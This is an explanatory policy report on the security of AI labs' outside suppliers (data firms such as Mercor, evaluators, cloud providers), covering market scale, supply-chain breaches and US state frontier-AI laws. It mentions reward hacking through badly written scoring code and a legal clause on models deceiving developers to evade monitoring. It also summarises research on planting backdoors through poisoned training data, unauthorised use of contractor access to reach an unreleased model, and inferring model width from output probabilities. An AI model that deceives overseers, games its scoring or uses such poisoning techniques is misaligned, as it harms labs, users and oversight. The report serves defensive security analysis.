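# Security of the contractors and suppliers behind AI labs, and whether to regulate them as critical infrastructure

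## The outside firms that help build AI models, and what they can reach

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, buy much of the work from other firms. These suppliers write training material, build simulated tasks for models to practise on, test models before release, and provide the software and computers that labs use. Labs guard their own systems, but suppliers also hold some of the same sensitive material. The question is who should make sure that suppliers guard it well, and in particular whether governments should treat AI development as critical infrastructure. US law reserves that status for systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on the country.

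A lab's security perimeter consists of the systems, people and premises that the lab controls and monitors directly. The model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, are kept inside this perimeter. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on rented computers, without the lab's misuse filters or monitoring.

Weights get most of the attention in policy debates, perhaps too much. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) warned that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and weights now. It lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures (the designs that the weights fill in), weights, application programming interfaces (APIs), and software development kits. An API lets an outside program send a model questions and receive answers without touching the weights. A software development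 kit is a package of ready-made code for building on a model. Most suppliers deal with several of these components and never see the weights.

### From raw data to limited release

A lab first trains a model on a huge body of text, images and code, gathered largely from the web and licensed collections. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Later stages, together called post-training, make it useful, and most of the human work that labs buy goes into them. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of one large data supplier, describes how demand shifted towards this work. In supervised fine-tuning, experts write sample answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

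Mercor, a San Francisco data supplier founded in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists as contractors to do this work. Much of their output consists of rubrics, or scoring guides. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives the example of a software engineer who checks a model's code for security flaws and then writes a rubric for measuring improvement. It adds that the labs' engineers use such rubrics to grade answers and define what a good one looks like.

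The lab sends the engineer instructions on which skills to work on, which faults to penalise and how to settle borderline cases, because the engineer needs to know what the lab wants to write a useful rubric. A competitor who read the instructions for a few dozen projects would have a fair idea of what the lab's next model is meant to do. The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) that a 2026 breach at Mercor may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, and judged that a training method is harder for a rival to replicate than a dataset. Mercor also keeps identity documents and recorded interviews because it has to know who its workers are, and these are worth stealing even though they have nothing to do with AI.

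Mercor has several rivals. Scale AI dominated the trade until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion. According to *Top 10 data annotators for AI labs*, which relies on CNBC's reporting, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI then left Scale because no lab wanted to give unreleased data to a firm nearly half owned by a direct competitor. By then, Surge AI, which has taken no outside investment, had overtaken Scale in revenue. *The AI 100* (Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners, 2026) describes Handshake, a newer rival, as a former job board that has become a core data company. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

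Some suppliers sell training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring on which a model trains by trial and error. In a replica of a company's expense software, for example, the model is told to file a claim, clicks and types its way through, and is scored by a small program that checks whether the right entry exists. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Deeptune, a New York startup that Mercor bought in July 2026, spent two years building such replicas. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts the number of recreated business applications in the hundreds. The builder of an environment writes both the task and the check, and so decides what counts as success. If the lab runs the builder's code on its own machines, it has code written by outsiders inside its security perimeter.

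Before release, evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims. Irregular, a security company that figures in the supplier incidents of 2026, tests models' hacking abilities. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model, including the ability to train it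 further. Evaluators mostly get black-box access, often for days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even black-box access can be sensitive, because an evaluator testing whether a model could help build malware, for example, may need a version that does not refuse. The lab may therefore supply a "helpful-only" model, trained without refusals, or switch off the separate programs (classifiers) that screen for dangerous requests. This reduced-safeguard access lets evaluators do things with the model that paying customers cannot. Some evaluators may soon work inside a lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document that Anthropic published ahead of selling shares to the public, reports that the company will take in embedded evaluators.

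A lab may next release a model to only chosen organisations. These early-access partners are closer to customers than to suppliers, but their access resembles an evaluator's and there can be many more of them. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic extended Glasswing, its restricted programme for a powerful model called Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries in June 2026. They included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations.

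Individual contractors work at every stage of model development. Some work for a data supplier, which may serve several labs at once. Others contract directly with a lab and have an account on its systems. Those accounts are inside the lab's security perimeter, though the contractors' laptops, home networks and other clients may well be outside it.

### Software, clouds and the supplier's own suppliers

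All of this runs on software and machines that somebody else made. LiteLLM, for example, is a free, open-source library that programmers build into their own products to connect them to AI services. The Next Web reported that it had 97 million downloads a month and was present in an estimated 36% of cloud environments. A lab can depend on LiteLLM without having chosen it, because a supplier may have built it into its own product years ago.

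That reach makes software supply-chain attacks worthwhile. The attacker corrupts software that all the victims use, and they then install the malicious code themselves, typically through a routine update. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes the method as planting malware in code libraries that programmers widely use. Once installed, the malware can collect any secrets accessible on the machine, such as cloud passwords, database logins and keys to AI services.

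Mercor's software included LiteLLM, which made LiteLLM's maintainers a fourth party to Mercor's customers. A lab's supplier is a third party, and the supplier's own supplier is a fourth party, with which the lab has no contract. To reach the fourth party, the lab has to put a flow-down clause in its contract with the supplier, requiring the supplier to meet the lab's security duties and impose them on its subcontractors. Such a clause can do little to bind volunteers who give their code away, because they have signed nothing.

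Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest suppliers. They own many of the data centres where labs train and run their models, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Analytics providers, which record how customers use a website or a product, are much smaller. They may know the names and email addresses of a lab's customers but nothing about its models.

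### What each type of supplier holds

The table shows the access each kind of firm usually has, though individual contracts may differ. Contracts between labs and suppliers are private, so the evidence is uneven. Charnock and colleagues surveyed what evaluators receive, and press coverage of Mercor shows what a data supplier stores. The other rows are mainly inferences from what the work requires.

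| Supplier type | Training data and instructions to annotators | Unreleased or reduced-safeguard models | Credentials | Internal names and plans | Workers' identity documents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers (Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Snorkel AI) | Yes, for their own projects | Often, through a page for rating answers | Yes | Yes, as far as the instructions give them away | Yes, in bulk | Normally no |
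| Builders of training environments (Deeptune) | Yes: tasks and scoring code | Sometimes, to check that a task works | Some | Yes: the skills a lab wants next | Few | Normally no |
| Evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Irregular) | Rarely | Yes, sometimes both | Yes: keys to a test version | Yes: model names, release timing | Own staff only | Normally no |
| Individual contractors | The part they work on | Sometimes | Yes: their own logins | In part | Their own | Normally no |
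| Early-access partners | No | Yes, unreleased; safeguards vary | Yes: keys to the model | Some | No | Normally no |
| Software makers | No | No | Not by design, though their code runs beside them | No | No | No |
| Cloud providers | Yes, in storage | Yes, running on their machines | Yes | Some | Sometimes, in storage | Yes, in storage and in use |
| Analytics providers | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No, but customers' contact details | No |

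The last column is nearly empty. Cloud providers are the main exception, because the weights have to be on a machine for the model to run. A lab can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips need them in usable form, so their safety depends heavily on the provider's security. Charnock and colleagues describe a way to give evaluators white-box access while the weights stay with the lab, by letting them analyse the model's internals through an API.

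The column hardly matters for a lab that publishes its weights. Such a lab's secrets are its data and methods, which data suppliers hold.

### A copy, a key, or a hand in the training

"Access" covers three different things, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

A supplier may hold copies of files, such as the annotator instructions on Mercor's servers or an evaluator's notes on how it got past a model's filters. The lab cannot see who opens these files, take them back or undo a leak. It can only send less in the first place, require encryption and set a date for deletion.

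A supplier may instead hold a key, such as a password, a login token or the string of characters that unlocks an API. The lab keeps the asset itself and lets the supplier use it. It can log and cap requests, and it can cancel the key within minutes if it notices something wrong. Until then, a thief can do whatever the supplier could. That may be quite a lot if the key gives access to a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack.

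The line between key and copy is not perfectly clean, because someone with a key can, with patience, use it to copy something. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. This is possible because, in its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of *V* × *h* numbers to get one score for each of the *V* word-pieces in its vocabulary. Every list of scores the model can produce therefore lies in a space of only *h* dimensions, where *h* might be a few thousand and *V* 100,000. Someone who collects more than *h* such lists from varied questions can count how many are independent of one another, and that count is *h*, the width of the model. This reveals far less than stealing the weights would, but the lab may never have meant to disclose the width.

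The remaining kind of access is the power to change what the model learns. Data suppliers and builders of training environments have it, and so, in a small way, does every contractor who rates answers. Suppose a few raters keep giving high marks to code with a certain subtle flaw. Their logins are valid and their files arrive through the proper channel. If nobody at the lab catches the pattern, training pushes the model towards writing flawed code, which is called data poisoning. In a variant called a neural backdoor, the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary testing can miss it.

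Sherman's most important point for any security rule is that access controls and encryption, the standard remedies for theft, would not properly deal with poisoning. They keep outsiders away from data, but the poisoner may be someone whose job is to supply it. Sherman instead proposes filtering out suspicious training examples and testing how the finished model behaves. Damage can also occur without an attacker, since a carelessly written scoring program in a training environment can teach a model to cheat.

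A large data supplier probably has all three kinds of access. Evaluators mostly have keys and copies of their own findings. The maintainers of a software library may have no access, but an attacker who corrupts the library can still get the keys of everyone who installed it.

### The size of the market, and who shares whom

Mercor's finances are the best public guide to the scale of the business. The company took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build general-purpose models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) cites the chief executive's statement that annualised revenue (the current pace extended over a full year) passed $2 billion in June. Investors valued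 the company at $20 billion in November, twice its October 2025 valuation.

Mercor's annualised revenue figures reportedly count everything customers pay, including the large share that goes straight to the experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A Chinese summary of the 2026 documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts that share at about two-thirds, which would leave Mercor with roughly $200 million of the half-year's total.

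Figures for the whole market are much less reliable. *AI Data Labeling Startup Statistics* (Bonenkamp, 2026) quotes an estimate by the research firm Mordor Intelligence of $2.32 billion for AI data labelling in 2026, and one by Grand View Research of $3.77 billion for a broader category in 2024. The Mordor figure is hard to reconcile with Mercor's accounts. At its June pace, Mercor alone would bill $2 billion in a year, which leaves about $300 million for Surge, Scale, Handshake, Snorkel and everyone else. Mordor may exclude the pay that passes through to experts, or some of the expert work that Mercor sells. Several billion dollars a year in gross spending seems a safer guess than either published number.

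Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two younger labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a customer, but *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the 2026 breach. According to Contrary Research, Surge has contracts with a majority of the most valuable frontier labs and helped train both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. At least two leading labs, Google and Anthropic, have therefore used both suppliers. A shared supplier holds secrets that its customers would never show each other. Evaluators pose a milder version of this problem. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review models for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

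The workforces also overlap, though the headline numbers overstate how many people see the labs' material. Mercor advertises a network of more than five million experts and Surge has over a million, but these are pools to recruit from. When Mercor's revenue was running at about $500 million a year, *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* reported a little over 30,000 experts at work. That is still a large workforce, and many of them use personal laptops.

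Labs left Scale within months of Meta buying a stake in it, before anyone had reported a leak, because Meta was a rival. They have been more willing to share a supplier that no rival owns, and Mercor's range of customers is growing. Foody writes that Mercor's lab and corporate clients draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training systems, and presents this as an advantage. The company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, and hopes to win clients there, including Chinese model developers.

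## How a supplier's security risk differs from the lab's own

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND on how a lab should protect itself, gave two reasons for concentrating on the weights. A thief who has them gets the product of all the lab's spending on computing power, data and research, ready to use. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are huge and few people need to read them whole. RAND advised labs to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access. Much of what suppliers hold is training data, which RAND set aside, noting that labs often scrape or buy it and so control it less.

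Irregular, an evaluator whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND work, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
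| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Others have built on these levels. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a proposal for a national sprint to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants who are writing an SL5 standard whose scope includes supply chains and insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts labs at roughly SL3.

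*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel, is the work most relevant to suppliers. It uses a workshop of 20 experts to extend the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 routes of attack, including vendors with access to information. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Instructions to annotators are much closer to this kind of know-how than to a weights file.

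A secret held by several organizations is only as safe as the least secure of them. If a lab at SL3 sends its instructions to a supplier at SL1, a moderately skilled criminal can steal them from the supplier.

### Logs the lab cannot read

A lab can record who opens each file on its own systems and from which machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect labs at the third level to have software that flags unusual behaviour by staff accounts and systems that stop sensitive files from leaving. Both depend on records that the lab collects itself. When a file moves to a supplier, keeping those records is up to the supplier, which may not do so.

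When a supplier holds a lab's data, the lab may learn of a theft only when the supplier reports it or the thief advertises the data. On 30 March 2026 a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. Soon afterwards, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much of this was annotated data or labs' methods and how much was information about Mercor's experts. Meta had to act on suspicion when it paused its work with Mercor within days of the claim. If the files had been on Meta's own servers, its logs might have shown what was taken.

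Access keys are a little better, because the lab can log the requests made with them, but it still cannot see who is making those requests. If a thief is patient, the log entries will look much the same as an honest evaluator's. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model.

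The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies including the US National Security Agency, tells organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and to make sure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them. But a supplier with poor logs may discover an incident late or never.

### Tens of thousands of remote workers

A lab usually interviews its employees, gives them a managed laptop and puts them among colleagues who would notice if a different person turned up. A data supplier recruits far more people, often for short projects, and most of them work from home. It may check a passport and record an interview at the start, but after that its systems recognise only the account, which the worker can lend or sell and a thief can steal. Document checks also don't catch an applicant with genuine papers who is secretly working for somebody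 else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this candidate placement and list it among the ways to attack labs themselves.

A supplier's size makes the problem worse even if its identity checks are good. Mercor had a little over 30,000 experts at work when the press last reported a figure. If its checks failed for one worker in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have about 30 people with false identities at any one time, and about 60 over a year if the whole workforce were replaced once. A lab with 3,000 employees and the same error rate would have three at any one time.

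Someone must also close the account of every worker who leaves. The experts in the RAND workshop rated former employees among the risks that even the weakest attackers could exploit, because such risks depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The usual working arrangements at a data supplier would fail RAND's benchmark for protecting know-how by its third level, which bans personal devices for AI research. The fourth level limits remote work to approved fixed locations, and the fifth forbids it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote these rules for labs to apply to whichever techniques they consider sensitive, and a lab could reasonably decide that a rubric for grading tax returns does not need such protection. But other people can read what is on a worker's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries,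 in which 91% of attempts to read sensitive information just by looking around succeeded. That experiment took place in offices, where a stranger might attract more attention than in the places where remote contractors work.

### One supplier, several labs' secrets

Sherman warns of single points of failure among the companies that supply key data, and asks whether, for example, too few of them supply training data on cybersecurity. The arithmetic below illustrates what concentration changes. Its numbers are illustrative, and the 3% rate is assumed, not measured.

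Suppose a lab has 20 suppliers, each with a 3% chance of a breach in any year, and that the breaches are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 get through the year unharmed is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%.

A lab with many suppliers should thus expect a breach every couple of years, even if each supplier is fairly careful.

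If four labs each use a separate supplier, the chance that all four suffer a breach in the same year is 0.03^4, or less than one in a million. If they share one supplier, the chance is 3%.

When four labs share a supplier instead of each using its own, the average number of labs hit per year stays at 0.12, and the chance that at least one is hit falls from about 11% to 3%. But a breach of the shared supplier hits all four at once. Each lab's own risk is 3% either way, so no lab has much reason to pay extra for a supplier of its own. If all four lose their secrets together, none falls behind the others, but all lose ground to whoever buys the data. A government might care about that more than any of the labs does.

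Supplier breaches are less independent than the calculation above assumes, because suppliers run much of the same software, hire from the same pool of workers and attract the same criminals. Suppose each supplier's 3% annual risk includes a 1% chance of a corrupted software library that all suppliers use, and the rest comes from its own mistakes. The chance of at least one breach among the 20 suppliers then falls to about 34%, because some breaches coincide. But the chance that all four labs with separate suppliers are hit in one year rises to about 1%, more than ten thousand times the earlier figure, because separate contracts give little protection against a shared flaw.

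The example also treats the 3% as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. A supplier with four labs' secrets is worth more effort than a supplier with one lab's. But a large supplier can afford a proper security team, and four demanding customers can insist on one. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

### Flaws from the supplier's own suppliers

Mercor was breached through LiteLLM, an open-source library written outside the company. Labs use open-source software too, so they face the same danger, but when the software is in a supplier's systems, the lab has to rely on the supplier to address it.

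A lab can audit each outside component in its own software and try new ones on an isolated machine. It can also pin versions, which means fixing the exact release a program uses so that a corrupted update does not install automatically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put all these measures at the third level. The lab cannot apply them to a supplier's machines itself, but it can ask the supplier to, and the supplier would in turn have to ask its subcontractors.

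Attacks of this sort do not need great resources. The RAND workshop rated corrupting software components as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, but tampering with hardware as much harder for the weaker ones. One cited case involved PyTorch, a widely used free toolkit for training neural networks. In the last week of 2022, attackers replaced a component of its test version with a malicious package that took data from the machines that installed it. In another case, intruders used credentials stolen from a subcontractor to get into the systems of the US government's personnel office.

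The Australian guidance recommends that buyers require a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. When a library turns out to be compromised, such lists would help a lab find out that day which of its suppliers use it. That could save days, but it would not have prevented the theft.

### Corrupting what a model learns

A supplier of training data can do damage that an ordinary leak cannot, because its work becomes part of the model. The usual technical check, a checksum or digital signature, proves that the file a lab received is the file the supplier sent. According to the Australian guidance, this check cannot reveal changes made before the supplier signed the file. The guidance also cites joint government reporting that attackers already poison training data.

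*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

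The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

That experiment concerned the text a model first learns from, most of which does not come from data suppliers. A smaller test by the same team used data closer to what suppliers provide. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues note that labs often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate,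 but add that the practicality of this is less well studied.

The result is easy to overstate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the main experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether one would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

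Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), again with researchers from Anthropic, tested that last point in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data of which 0.1% was poisoned. The backdoor survived clean post-training that turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. With a rarer trigger, the success rate fell to 10.5%, and in a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but apparently not to teach it a more complicated behaviour.

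Data suppliers could undermine Hu and colleagues' assumption that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe". Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that this data often comes from third parties whose honesty the lab cannot fully verify. They tried to plant a backdoor in four models of up to 8 billion parameters by poisoning two successive training stages: the sample answers that a model imitates, and the ratings that then steer it. Poisoning only the sample answers had almost no effect after a clean rating stage. When both stages contained some poison, the backdoor returned, and in one version of the training neither stage's poison worked without the other's. A large data supplier may well provide both the answers and the ratings, and a lab that tests each stage separately could find no problem in either and still have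 a backdoored model.

Filtering the training data may not reliably prevent poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on short, apparently harmless answers that carried a hidden fondness for a target such as the United Kingdom. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably removed the effect, including a filter designed with exact knowledge of the attack and a defence in which a different model paraphrased every answer. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected that something was wrong. Of Sherman's two remedies for poisoning, these results favour testing the model over filtering the examples.

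Draganov and colleagues also disagree with Souly and colleagues about whether the effect of poisoned data depends on its share of the dataset or on the absolute number of bad examples. Draganov's team found that it followed the share, with 2,000 bad examples in 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in 10,000. If the share matters, a lab can protect itself by mixing the work of several suppliers, but mixing does little if the absolute number matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can even strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, though in small models and mostly with harmless traits such as a preference for owls. Which one matters probably depends on the behaviour, and a lab should not count on dilution.

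This evidence applies only loosely to data that experts write. Experts are in one respect better placed to corrupt a model than a stranger who posts on the web, because their work goes straight into the later stages of training. An expert who writes five examples a day would produce 250 in fifty working days. But labs pay a lot for each example, and other people often review them, whereas nobody reads the whole web. The experiments by Souly, Hu, Sanderson, Draganov and their colleagues had no human reviewers checking every item, and did not involve corrupted rubrics or training environments. They provide strong evidence that a dishonest supplier could alter a model, but little evidence about how often one would do so undetected.

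### What attackers want from a supplier

Criminals want data they can sell quickly, such as identity documents and passwords, which can be used for fraud or further break-ins. Labs' data is harder to price. According to Kannegieter, the thieves allegedly offered the Mercor material for $1 million non-exclusively, so they could have sold it several times. That price was very low if the files held even a modest part of the contractors' work, because Mercor was paying them more than $1.5 million a day at the time.

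A rival developer would want both that work and the instructions behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, and a rival lab has all of these. Kannegieter expects developers that trail the leaders, especially in China, to seek such data. The argument rests on Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese firms trained their models on huge numbers of Claude's answers. The accusation is evidence of motive, but it doesn't prove that any of the firms bought stolen files.

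States can want the same secrets, but they can also wait longer, and may use a supplier only as a way into the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recall that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, set up front companies and attacked five vendors before reaching their target. An intelligence service could also use a list of the engineers and doctors who work for AI labs, with their passports and recorded interviews, to recruit some of them. Data poisoning seems to suit states best, since it brings in no money and may take a year to have any effect. Draganov and colleagues describe how it might produce a model with a secret loyalty to whoever corrupted the data.

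Insiders already have access, so they don't need to break in. A contractor might sell a login, take revenge for a cancelled project or show a friend an unreleased model. Many leaks are unintentional. The experts in the RAND workshop worried most about people, particularly staff who reveal secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. A worker can cause such a leak just by mentioning a project's name without knowing that it is secret.

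### What suppliers do not have

Most suppliers, however, never hold the weights, so a thief who takes everything on a data supplier's servers still cannot run the lab's model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give immediate use of a model, while stolen know-how gives only the means to build one. They add that know-how can be more valuable in the long run because it carries over to later models.

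Keeping work outside the lab can also protect the lab. RAND's sequel treats compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only what they need, as the main principle for guarding know-how. A lawyer who writes rubrics through a supplier's website sees one project, but on the lab's payroll might also have access to its chat channels, shared documents and lunchtime conversations. RAND's 2024 advice to reduce the number of people near the weights also supports keeping this work outside, since it would be difficult to follow with tens of thousands of annotators on staff.

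This works better against a curious worker than against someone who breaks into the servers where the supplier stores all its projects together. A lab can respond by dividing its work among more suppliers. In the example above, a lab with 20 suppliers has a 46% chance of some breach each year, but each breach exposes only about a twentieth of its material. The average loss is the same as if one supplier with a 3% risk held everything. Dividing the work helps when the pieces are worth much less separately than together, which is probably true of instructions to annotators.

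## The security rules that reach AI suppliers today

The AI laws in force in December 2026, or due to take effect in January 2027, impose their duties on labs. A supplier has to meet those duties only if a lab passes them on by contract. Older cybersecurity and privacy laws bind some suppliers directly, but they are meant to protect essential services and personal data, not a lab's training methods.

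### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. Mercor, which sells training data, took in more than that in the first half of 2026, but the laws do not apply to it because it does not train such models. The laws also exclude any model trained with less computing power, however capable.

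California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address. Only one concerns theft: "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. Nothing on the list covers training data, instructions to annotators or access keys. Cloud providers are the main suppliers that hold weights, so a lab would have to describe the security of almost no others.

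The list requires the framework to explain how the lab uses third-party evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but not how those evaluators protect an unreleased model. Giving a model to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a lab can give an evaluator an unreleased model without first publishing a report on it. That probably makes outside testing easier to arrange.

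METR notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. If a lab promised to audit its data suppliers every year, the state could fine it for skipping an audit. But the lab doesn't have to make that promise, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason not to.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
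| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same test |
| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
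| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |

New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has since opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

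The text of New York's law that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in January lets a new state office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office could perhaps ask labs about breaches at their suppliers without a new law. The text also preserves a lab's right to argue that another company was responsible for a harm, which would be useful to the lab if a supplier's failure had contributed to that harm.

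Illinois is the only one of the three states to mention contractors in its audit rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each audit report to assess the lab's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of implementation "by the large frontier developer, its employees, and its contractors". An auditor could reasonably ask how the lab ensures contractors follow its framework. But the audit measures compliance with the Act's framework section, so if the lab's framework does not cover data suppliers, the auditor has little to test. In *Big tech, meet big oversight*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins advises organisations to consider how their vendor management may need to change before January 2027, although the Act sets no security standard for vendors.

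The auditor is another outsider who sees a lab's secrets. The Illinois law allows the lab to restrict note-taking and copying, and to require the auditor to read sensitive material on the lab's premises. Labs could put the same terms in their contracts with evaluators, but none of the state laws requires them to.

### Whether stolen training data is a reportable incident

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. An incident qualifies if it is any of the following:

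- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

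Suppose criminals copy a data supplier's whole archive of rubrics, sample answers and instructions from several labs. The archive contains no weights, nobody has lost control of a model, and no model has deceived its developer, so only the clause on catastrophic risk might apply. That clause is less likely to apply than it first appears. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. They count intangible property, and several labs' training methods could conceivably be worth that much.

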